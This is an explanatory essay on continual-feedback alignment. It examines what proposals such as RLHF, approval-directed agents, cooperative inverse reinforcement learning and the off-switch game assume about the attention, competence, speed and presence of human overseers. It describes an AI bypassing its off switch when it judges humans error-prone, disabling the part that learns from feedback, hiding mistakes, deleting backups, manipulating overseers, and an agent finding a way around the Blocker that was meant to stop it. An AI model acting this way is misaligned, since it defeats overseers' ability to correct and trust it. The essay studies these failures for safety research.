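# What Continual-Feedback Alignment Assumed About Its Human Overseers

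## What is continual-feedback alignment?

Continual-feedback alignment is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Designers rely on repeated feedback from a human overseer, the person or group whose judgments steer the system, instead of specifying human values completely in advance. They no longer have to foresee every situation, but the overseer has to notice when something goes wrong and say so in time.

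### Reward functions and reward models

Many of the proposals build on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries out actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn a higher score from a rule called the reward function. In a computer game, the designer can often use the game's own points, but for many ordinary tasks nobody knows how to write such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A simple rule that roughly captures such a task will often produce behavior that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote the rule.

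A reward model is a second model that learns to predict human ratings or comparisons and then scores behavior no person has looked at, so nobody has to write the scoring rule by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of a system's behavior, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time, so people kept comparing new behavior and their answers kept changing the reward that the system was learning to earn.

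The step from comparisons to scores resembles the Elo rating of chess players. If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of R(A) and clip B a total of R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the totals until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The system therefore learns about the task only from human judgments of a few samples.

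### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How long a system needs its overseer depends on how much it tries to learn. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, described the larger project in *What is ambitious value learning?*. Ambitious value learning means using human behavior to learn a utility function, a rule for rating how good any course of events is, well enough that an AI system could maximize it in every future situation. If this worked, the system could exceed human performance, because it would have learned what people care about and not just what they do.

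Narrow value learning means learning what people want in particular tasks or situations, and updating as things change. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, the researcher Paul Christiano contrasted it with a more ambitious kind. A fully ambitious system could keep pursuing a person's goals after they died and, if humanity disappeared, could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a software bug without introducing new ones.

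The boundary between narrow and ambitious value learning is not sharp. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah ranked narrow learners by the range of situations they handle, from one that works out which food a person likes to one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them. A narrow learner that behaved well on all possible inputs would amount to an ambitious one. A system with narrow knowledge needs continual feedback when it acts on its own for a long time, because the goals it has learned go out of date. A narrow system that books one appointment doesn't need continual feedback, since it can finish and stop.

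### The control-theory argument

Shah made the general case for feedback in *Human-AI Interaction*, an essay dated 15 January 2019. It belongs to a series on value learning that began in 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The argument starts with a car that has to drive itself from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, a programmer could compute every turn of the wheel beforehand, but would need to predict the weather, the movements of all the other cars and the friction along every stretch of road, and small mistakes would compound. With sensors, the car can detect that it has left its lane and steer back, even if nobody predicted why it would leave.

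Engineers call the precomputed plan open-loop control and the sensing version closed-loop control. Shah pointed out that for motion tasks, engineers can build feedback controllers that provably reach the goal safely even when an adversary pushes on the system, as long as the pushes are limited in size. Without sensors, no such guarantee is possible in most environments, because for nearly any fixed plan, some push would defeat it.

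Shah then applied the argument to values. Ambitious value learning resembles the precomputed route because the learned utility function has to give the right answer in circumstances that no one has yet considered. New technologies and environments change what people want. These changes correspond to the wind and the other cars in the analogy, and data about what people want corresponds to the sensor.

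Shah claimed only that any alignment proposal needs some way of taking in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. Shah did not claim that an AI system must consult a person every few timesteps, or that the feedback must be an explicit part of the design. The word "human" was also shorthand, and in the essay that closed the series, Shah allowed idealized humans or good enough imitations of people to fill the role. Elsewhere, Shah counted iterated amplification and debate among the methods that collect feedback implicitly. Shah considered explicit feedback one good way to make sure that a system gets some feedback, but listed difficulties with it.

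So the argument is more a case against fixed plans than a case for any particular overseer. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) later makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, but replaces the car with a rocket to Mars. Spacecraft reach Mars by correcting their course on the way, because turbulence and uneven thrust would throw off even a perfect aim at launch. The essay also argues that there is reason for optimism about weak overseers, because controllers are often much simpler than what they control, as a thermostat is simpler than the air currents in a house.

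The thermostat is an easy case, though, because its thermometer measures the quantity that matters and someone has already set the target temperature. People have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is doing what they want. The essay suggests frequent evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internals as possible sensors. These would reduce how much monitoring people have to do, but someone would still have to decide which results count as bad.

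An overseer's preferences may also change. Kanwal and Tran object that most approaches to alignment treat preferences as fixed targets, when evidence from psychology and behavioral economics shows that people form preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with adaptive technology. An AI system that talks to its overseer every day might change what the overseer wants, and the overseer's feedback would then partly reflect the system's own influence.

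Feedback can cause problems even in ordinary engineering. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) warn that feedback can produce oscillations or runaway behavior when badly applied, and that it can carry sensor noise into the system. A closed loop's performance is limited by the quality and timing of its measurements. In continual-feedback alignment, those measurements are the overseer's judgments, so performance depends on how good the judgments are and how quickly they arrive.

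### A drift example

A small illustration, with invented numbers, makes the dependence on timing concrete. Suppose that a system's behavior drifts away from what its overseer wants at a steady 0.2 units an hour. The overseer checks every 5 hours, and a correction takes 1 hour to arrive. At the first check the error is 1.0 unit. When the correction arrives the error has grown to 1.2. The correction removes the 1.0 that the overseer saw, 0.2 remains, and the cycle repeats. Hence

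largest error = drift rate × (checking interval + response delay) = 0.2 × (5 + 1) = 1.2 units.

Researchers on communication networks use the same sum to describe stale information. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) defines "peak age" as the delay of the previous update plus the time between its arrival and the next one's. In the illustration, the peak age is 6 hours, which is how old the overseer's last effective look at the system is just before a new correction takes effect.

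With steady drift, doubling the response delay to 2 hours raises the largest error only from 1.2 to 1.4 units. But when errors compound, delay can make control impossible. Åström's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) give the example of balancing a stick upright. Shorter sticks fall faster, and robust control requires the rate at which the fall accelerates, multiplied by the reaction delay, to stay below about a third. A person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds therefore needs a stick longer than about half a meter, however much they practice. A camera-based system with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of about 4 centimeters.

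The sensor must also convey a minimum amount of information. The data-rate theorem, a classical result in control theory, holds that the information reaching a controller must keep pace with the growth of the errors it is meant to contain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, proved a version for the sensor itself. They add up the base-2 logarithms of the factors by which the unstable parts of the system grow at each step. If the sensor supplies fewer bits per step than this total, no controller can keep the error bounded. One error that doubles every step requires at least 1 bit per step, and two independent errors of that kind require 2. A plain choice between two answers carries at most 1 bit. The theorem covers linear systems, and nobody has shown that AI drift follows linear dynamics, so it makes the comparison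 with overseers somewhat more precise but does not prove anything about them.

### Four assumptions about the overseer

To serve as the sensor in such a loop, a person needs attention, competence, speed and presence. Evidence can count for or against the assumption that people meet these requirements, and each one is tested below.

Attention means that the overseer examines the system's behavior at each check, and keeps doing so when most checks find nothing wrong. In the illustration, an overseer who approves the behavior at every second check without examining it in effect doubles the interval from the scheduled 5 hours to 10, and the largest error rises to 2.2 units.

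Competence means that the overseer can tell good behavior from bad in the work under review, including work the overseer could not have done. If the overseer attends every check but recognizes only half of the error each time, the rest accumulates, and the peaks climb from 1.2 toward 2.2 units. An overseer who mistakes worse behavior for better does far more damage because each correction adds to the error, and successive checks would find errors of 1, 3, 7 and 15 units.

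Occasional slips by overseers matter less than consistent blind spots. Christiano and colleagues' reward model assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, and enough comparisons will average such noise out. A consistent blind spot does not average out, because the reward model learns it along with everything else. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which reads RLHF as a control problem, similarly treats the accuracy and coverage of the reward model as the binding limit on how well RLHF can align a system.

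Speed means that the overseer's checks and corrections keep pace with the system. It depends on bandwidth, which is how many decisions an overseer can process in a given time and how much information about each. If the system in the illustration worked ten times as fast and drifted ten times as fast, the old schedule would let the error reach 12 units. Keeping the error to 1.2 units would require a check every 30 minutes and a correction within 6 minutes. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, expects pressure toward greater speed, since companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by people. *Out of Control* (2025), a position paper that calls for more control theory in alignment, already identifies human oversight as a bottleneck for many alignment techniques and proposes estimation methods that get more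 out of each human judgment.

Unlike a person balancing a stick, operators can pause the system after each round of changes until the checks are done, as *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* recommends. Pausing removes the feedback delay but takes time, so it helps only where the operator is willing to wait.

Presence means that the overseer stays involved for as long as the system acts, including after training, and can be reached when the system needs feedback. Christiano's defense of the narrow approach relies on this, because it assumes that AI systems can keep gathering data and querying their users as the relationship between people and AI changes. In the illustration, no checks happen without an overseer, and the error reaches 33.6 units after a week and keeps growing.

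An overseer's absence would do no harm if nothing drifted. The usual reason to expect drift is distribution shift, when a system's situations change so that earlier feedback no longer covers them. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons will still score this year's behavior, and the score alone doesn't show whether those comparisons still apply.

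## What did the early proposals require of the overseer?

Several authors writing between 2014 and 2019 were often open about needing a competent overseer. They said much less about how fast the overseer must answer, or what the system should do if nobody answers.

### Approval-directed agents

In December 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. His essay, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a system, Arthur, and a person, Hugh, whom Christiano called the overseer. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

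Most of the time, the real Hugh doesn't rate Arthur's actions. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without watching them. The imagined Hugh can also think about each decision for longer than a real person practically could, with help from powerful computers and many assistants. In one version he gets a few hours per question, which Christiano thought safer than a very long time because years of reflection might change Hugh's priorities.

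This solves the speed problem in theory, but the imagined Hugh still has to be competent. Christiano wrote that the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. Suppose the best move in a chess game is a sacrifice that leads to a win twelve moves later. If Hugh would not understand the sacrifice even after long thought, he would rate it badly. Arthur would predict the bad rating and play something else, even if it had seen the win. Arthur would also reject the sacrifice if it was too weak a player to predict that Hugh would understand it.

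Christiano proposed getting around the limit by having Hugh judge smaller steps. Hugh could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine, instead of rating the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions each second and the imagined Hugh thinks carefully about each one, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also advise Hugh, or oversee a more powerful successor. All this assumes that steps which look good one at a time add up to behavior Hugh would approve of. Christiano expected that only if Hugh's judgments are coherent. One of three "big concerns" in the Arbital essay was that the overseer might have to be extremely powerful, though Christiano was cautiously optimistic about it.

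Christiano also considered an apathetic Hugh who evaluated proposed actions only superficially. Christiano thought the resulting agent would behave lackadaisically, not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. People would quickly notice the mistake unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it, but a system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

That is plausible if apathy makes the ratings bland. If Hugh rated every action 0.5, Arthur would have no reason to choose one over another. But Hugh can also give a bad action a high rating if he judges it superficially. Suppose Arthur has two ways to speed up a company's website, and one of them deletes the backups to free up space. A careful Hugh would rate the sound method 0.8 and the other 0.1. A Hugh who looks only at the promised speed might rate the sound method 0.8 and the other 0.9. Arthur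 would then delete the backups, without being malicious or lethargic. The more options Arthur searches through, the more likely it is to find one whose flaws a quick look would miss.

Christiano saw the risk that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find actions Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that no part of the system would search for Hugh's errors. But an apathetic Hugh would rate those decisions just as superficially. His apathy probably wouldn't make Arthur hostile, but it could make Arthur harmful, and someone more attentive than Hugh would have to notice the harm.

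Even a careful Hugh needs some skill with the rating scale. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

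Christiano suggested that Hugh give bad ratings to risky behavior, or penalize a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, this requires precise ratings. Suppose a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0 and staying put always earns the same rating. If the risk of collapse is one in a hundred, Arthur will stay put only if that rating is above 0.99. If the risk is one in ten thousand, the rating has to be above 0.9999. Few people rate anything that precisely. Christiano noted that the job is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering, but this demands more of Hugh.

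Hugh, the human overseer, still has to be available some of the time. In high-stakes settings, Christiano wanted Hugh to make Arthur, the agent, sometimes consult him in person even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it only believes it knows. Arthur also needs data to learn to predict Hugh, and Christiano acknowledged that data about what a user approves of is much scarcer than data about what causes what.

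### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. At every step, both observe the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. The robot gradually works out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

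In the full game, the human is present and acting at every step. The researchers also defined an apprenticeship version with a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. During deployment the robot gets no further evidence about the reward, so its best policy is to act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. This is safe only if the human's preferences don't change, which is true in the game because its reward function is fixed by definition. The control-theory argument for feedback started from the opposite premise, that what people want changes with their circumstances.

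The human also has to be a good teacher. In an example from the paper, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, to show the robot which they prefer. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who only tries to do the task well makes two staples. A robot that expects this behavior infers that the human strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

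To find such a demonstration, the human has to know how the robot will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea without human participants, in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. A simulated human who drove straight to the best spot and stayed there taught the robot less, on all three measures, than one who took a route past several good spots. In their mathematics, the researchers also assumed that a designer could program both players to follow an agreed plan. They called this "clearly infeasible in reality", but thought it might help in training people to teach better.

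Later work relaxed some of these demands. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally and made larger problems solvable. But their method is faster because it treats the human as fully informed. Researchers now often call such games assistance games. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero is the first scalable way of solving them. Its developers demonstrated it in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals.

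### The off-switch game

Feedback is useless if the system can ignore it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot can act at once, which is worth some amount U to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U.

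Writing π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Waiting is the best option when Δ is above zero. A perfectly rational human allows every good action and stops every bad one. With such a human Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Being switched off is then good news for the robot, since it means that the action would have been harmful.

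The result depends on the human being right often enough. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a perfect human is worth 7, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e. At an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 5, so the robot waits. At 40%, waiting is worth only 3, so the robot estimates that it would serve the human better by bypassing the switch.

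| What the robot believes about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of +10, 30% chance of −10 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −10 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 34% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait for the human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects its own action to be. As the robot grows more confident, it tolerates fewer human mistakes, whether or not its confidence is justified. It tolerates more mistakes when a disaster is possible, provided it knows about the disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the robot believes it knows U exactly, waiting is optimal only with a rational human.

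They also worked out a condition for the case where the robot's belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot waits if and only if

(|μ| / σ²) × Pr(C) < E[π′].

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. If the human's choices don't depend on that value, the switch stops the robot at random, so the right side is zero and the robot has no reason to wait.

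To explore the condition, the researchers assumed a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. In one setting of their model, the human allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time and an action worth 0.1 about 52% of the time. This assumption is generous, since people can also misunderstand the decisions that matter most. In the paper's example of such a failure, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and the researchers wrote that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

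Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the overseer any pattern of errors, including different error rates for good and bad actions. Their model can therefore include an overseer who approves everything. In the 70% example, waiting for such a person is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch protects nobody because the overseer never uses it. Wängberg and colleagues also noted that people may be unable to process information quickly enough, as in stock trading on a scale of milliseconds.

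The original game doesn't count any loss from waiting and assumes that the human always answers. In the 70% example, a human with perfect judgment might answer only some requests, and the robot might drop the rest, which would then be worth 0. Waiting would be worth 7 multiplied by the share of requests answered, so it would beat acting at once only if the human answered more than 57% of them.

The game also assumes that the human can see what the robot is proposing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption. When the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. A rational AI always defers to a better-informed human and never to a less informed one. This information gap seems a more serious problem for oversight than random error, because AI systems will often have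 read files and run tests that their overseers haven't.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They listed a game with repeated decisions as future work, and noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They also warned designers against simply making robots more uncertain, because an underconfident robot is less useful. Hadfield-Menell's slides in *The Off Switch* list telling whether a shutdown is necessary as one of the challenges of designing a switch. *The Oversight Game* addresses another gap, which is when to call on human oversight if the capacity for it is limited.

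### Shah on what people have to do

Rohin Shah's January 2019 essay *The human side of interaction* discussed the overseer's role. According to his summary in *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019), an AI system has to interpret any feedback through some assumption about what the feedback means, and people may need training to give feedback that fits the assumption.

The training an overseer needs depends on the method. In inverse reward design, the system treats a reward function written by a person as evidence about what the person wants, and relies on it only in the situations the person had in mind. The designer has to test the reward function thoroughly in the training environment, but doesn't have to foresee what it would reward elsewhere. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, people have to demonstrate the task nearly as well as it can be done. In cooperative inverse reinforcement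 learning, they have to teach instead, as in the paperclip example, so someone who moved from one system to the other would have to learn new habits.

Iterated amplification and debate may avoid part of the problem, because systems that learn to reason like people would also learn how people interpret one another. Still, a debate judge has to reward the side that gave more true and useful information, not the more entertaining one. Shah also wanted overseers to think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep options open, so that AI systems would learn to do the same.

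Shah hoped that this strict phase would be short and that overseers could relax somewhat once the systems had learned the relevant concepts. This is reasonable for general habits such as keeping options open, since a system that has learned such a habit may not need to learn it again. It is less convincing for people's specific preferences, which Shah expected to change with circumstances. The overseer would have to stay strict unless the system could notice by itself when what it had learned about them was out of date.

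The same newsletter covers Christiano's work on reward engineering, which assumes that human judgments are inconsistent and unreliable. Christiano suggested choosing actions that the overseer would not rank below any alternative in a direct comparison. Because inconsistent rankings can make this impossible, the proposal guaranteed only that the agent wouldn't choose an option unambiguously worse than another. For evaluations that require too many resources to repeat often, Christiano proposed training on a small number of them. Shah doubted that a few evaluations would contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants.

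### The difficulties Shah listed

In *Human-AI Interaction*, Shah listed three difficulties with explicit feedback. One comes from the system. If it maximizes its current estimate of the reward, it can rate shutting down the part that learns from people as a good plan, because nothing would change the estimate afterwards. One possible answer was to make the system uncertain about the reward, as in the off-switch game.

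As AI systems become more capable, they may need feedback on situations that are too hard for people to understand. Shah was optimistic about this for two reasons. First, if the remaining questions are that hard, people have probably already answered the simple ones, and that has probably removed the risk of human extinction. Second, better AI would bring better tools for understanding the questions, including AI assistants that do part of the thinking, as in recursive reward modeling, or even enhanced brains.

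A question can be hard to answer even when the value involved is simple, whereas the first reason treats hard questions as questions about unusual or subtle values. Everyone responsible for a bank's software wants it to be free of deliberate back doors, but finding one in a million lines of code is hard. If the overseer misses a back door, the system receives approval for it, so the overseer has not settled the simple part of the reward in any useful sense.

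The argument from better tools is stronger, because people already use computers to check work they couldn't check by hand. But it holds only if the tools improve at least as fast as the systems they help judge, and if somebody makes sure the tools are trustworthy.

The remaining difficulty Shah raised is that people are still finding out what they want, and an AI system might manipulate them along the way. The driver in the car analogy already knows that the destination is Los Angeles and only has to stay on the road. Shah offered no comparable reassurance about this difficulty, and concluded that designers would also have to manage how people learn what they want.

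Shah was still optimistic overall. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported that he gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that researchers would correct safety problems as they came up. This argument also relies on feedback, with AI researchers as the overseers. They would have to notice, understand and fix the problems before the next generation of systems arrived.

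It is therefore unfair to say that the early authors overlooked human limits, at least limits of competence. In the table, "stated" means the authors named the requirement or built it into their definitions, and "implicit" means the proposal relies on it without naming it.

| Proposal | Attention | Competence | Speed | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | Stated: the imagined Hugh considers each action at length | Stated: the lesser ability limits quality | Not needed for imagined ratings | Stated for high-stakes decisions |
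| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, full game | Stated: the human sees every step | Stated: the human knows the reward | Implicit: the human keeps up with every step | Stated: the human acts throughout |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, apprenticeship version | Stated for the learning phase | Stated: the human knows the reward | Implicit in the learning phase | Not needed after the learning phase |
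| Off-switch game | Implicit: the human examines the proposal | Stated: the human must not err too often | Implicit: waiting costs nothing | Implicit: the human always answers |
| Inverse reward design | Stated for testing | Stated: the designer tests thoroughly | Not needed after testing | Not needed if the system acts cautiously in new situations |
| Shah's explicit feedback | Stated: overseers think carefully | Stated as a difficulty | Implicit | Stated for systems that act alone for a long time |

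## How much human time does continual feedback take?

Most of the early proposals needed an overseer who could keep up, but they rarely included an estimate of how many hours that would take. In 2016 researchers began to treat the overseer's time as a limited resource, and within about a year two experiments had measured how much of it a learning system uses.

### A limited oversight budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether dirt is visible on the floor.

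The signals that take little human time miss some mistakes. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone, and the floor looks just as clean if the robot throws away both. Asking people whether they have lost anything would catch the mistake, but the robot can't ask all the time. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight and suggested combining a few time-consuming evaluations with many quick, imperfect ones.

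"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its timesteps or episodes (complete attempts at the task) but still has to do well on all of them. The simplest approach is to ignore the episodes without a reward, but an agent that sees its reward on 10% of episodes then needs about ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards. To learn faster, it has to learn from the other 90% too, for example by training a model to predict the missing rewards. The cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer.

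It would also have to learn when these shortcuts fail. A robot that hides a mess under the rug gets a happy reaction from the user but does badly in a detailed evaluation. So Amodei and colleagues expected rare but reliable evaluations to discourage hiding things, though this works only if the evaluator looks under the rug.

Amodei and colleagues also considered having a person check risky actions before the agent takes them. They warned that the agent may try too many actions for this to be practical, or act too fast for people to judge. The agent would then have to decide which actions need checking and find something safe to do while it waits.

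People can't save this time by labeling one large dataset and reusing it forever, because feedback on a system's own behavior is specific to that system, as Christiano explained in another essay, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. If people rate the answers of a question-answering system, the system learns and starts giving different answers, which need new ratings. In image classification, researchers can reuse a dataset because the correct label for a picture doesn't depend on which model they train. Christiano already saw the time required as a serious obstacle to research, and one of his remedies was to train what is now called a reward model.

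Christiano also put the budget into simple arithmetic. If consulting the overseer costs ten times as much as running the policy (the part of the system that chooses actions), the system can afford to consult the overseer on fewer than a tenth of its decisions. Suppose the policy costs 1 unit per decision, the overseer costs k units, and the system consults the overseer on a fraction f of decisions. The average cost per decision is

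1 + f × k.

If consulting the overseer takes 10 times as long as running the policy (k = 10), consulting it on every decision multiplies the total time by 11. Consulting it on a tenth of decisions multiplies the total by 2, and on a hundredth by 1.1. When it is consulted on fewer than a tenth of decisions, the overseer takes less time overall than the policy does. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown might be minor compared with giving up reinforcement learning. For a human overseer, though, k is far larger than 10.

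### Watching every frame

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the most demanding kind of oversight, in which a person watches every action and blocks the bad ones before they happen. The aim was to train an agent without any accidents, because an agent that learns by trial and error normally has to cause an accident at least once before it learns not to.

The experiments used three Atari games. Losing a life in a game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

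For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. The overseers were two of the paper's authors. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions, and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

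The overseer needed time but hardly any skill, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Many accidents can't be avoided that late. In Pong, the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the loss. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later tackled such cases by having several Blockers check a predicted future before the agent acts.

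Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but a million frames would still contain about 100 deaths.

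An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. If the agent dies at the right moment, it gets to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until the agent found another way after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked so different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

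The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The corrections added little to the original 4.5 hours, so carefully rechecking labels can be worth far more than the time it takes. But someone had to do this after the overseer's work had supposedly ended. The researchers knew that something was wrong because the game records every death, whereas an office robot that throws away cellphones has no such counter.

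The Blocker itself could never be removed. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agents seem to have kept forgetting what they had learned about avoiding catastrophes, and had to cause one occasionally to relearn it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%.

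### The cost of labeling rare events

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how the human time would grow in harder settings. The time C that a person spends overseeing the agent is the time needed to judge one observation multiplied by the number of observations:

C = t_human × N_all.

To learn what a catastrophe looks like, the Blocker needs some number of examples, N_cat. The agent produces many safe observations for each catastrophic one. If ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic observation, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

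C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

In the Pong experiment, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the training data contained 120 catastrophes. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The ρ of 166 comes from an untrained agent that kept entering the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds.

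| Agent and overseer in Pong | t_human | ρ | N_cat | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Agent that mostly avoids catastrophes | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| The same careful agent, with the fastest possible overseer | 0.1 s | 100,000 | 120 | 14 days |

The 111 days are 24-hour days. Teaching the Blocker to recognize a paddle near the bottom of a screen would take someone working eight hours a day 333 days, and they would have to stay alert throughout.

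A safer agent therefore makes labeling take more human time. The Blocker needs as many examples of catastrophes as before, but the agent produces them less often, so the person has to watch more safe behavior to find each one. Agents that learn faster can make this worse, because they stop making instructive mistakes sooner. Faster overseers help only up to a point, since people need at least 0.1 seconds to process an observation.

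Some catastrophes are also hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing these frames would take a person at least a year. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

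They suggested several ways to save time. An agent could deliberately look for catastrophes early in training, which would lower ρ. Or the overseer could take breaks while the agent is far from danger and come back when it is about to enter a new room. But then a program has to decide when to call the overseer, and it must recognize every new kind of catastrophe without having been shown it, in time to call the overseer or block the action itself.

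### Judging a sample of behavior

Saunders and colleagues needed a person to watch every frame because a single missed catastrophe counted as a failure, but feedback on a sample of behavior may be enough to teach ordinary performance. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips lasting one to two seconds, and each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. With 700 answers, simulated robots learned to walk, swim or reach for a target nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. For Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 answers, or about five hours of work.

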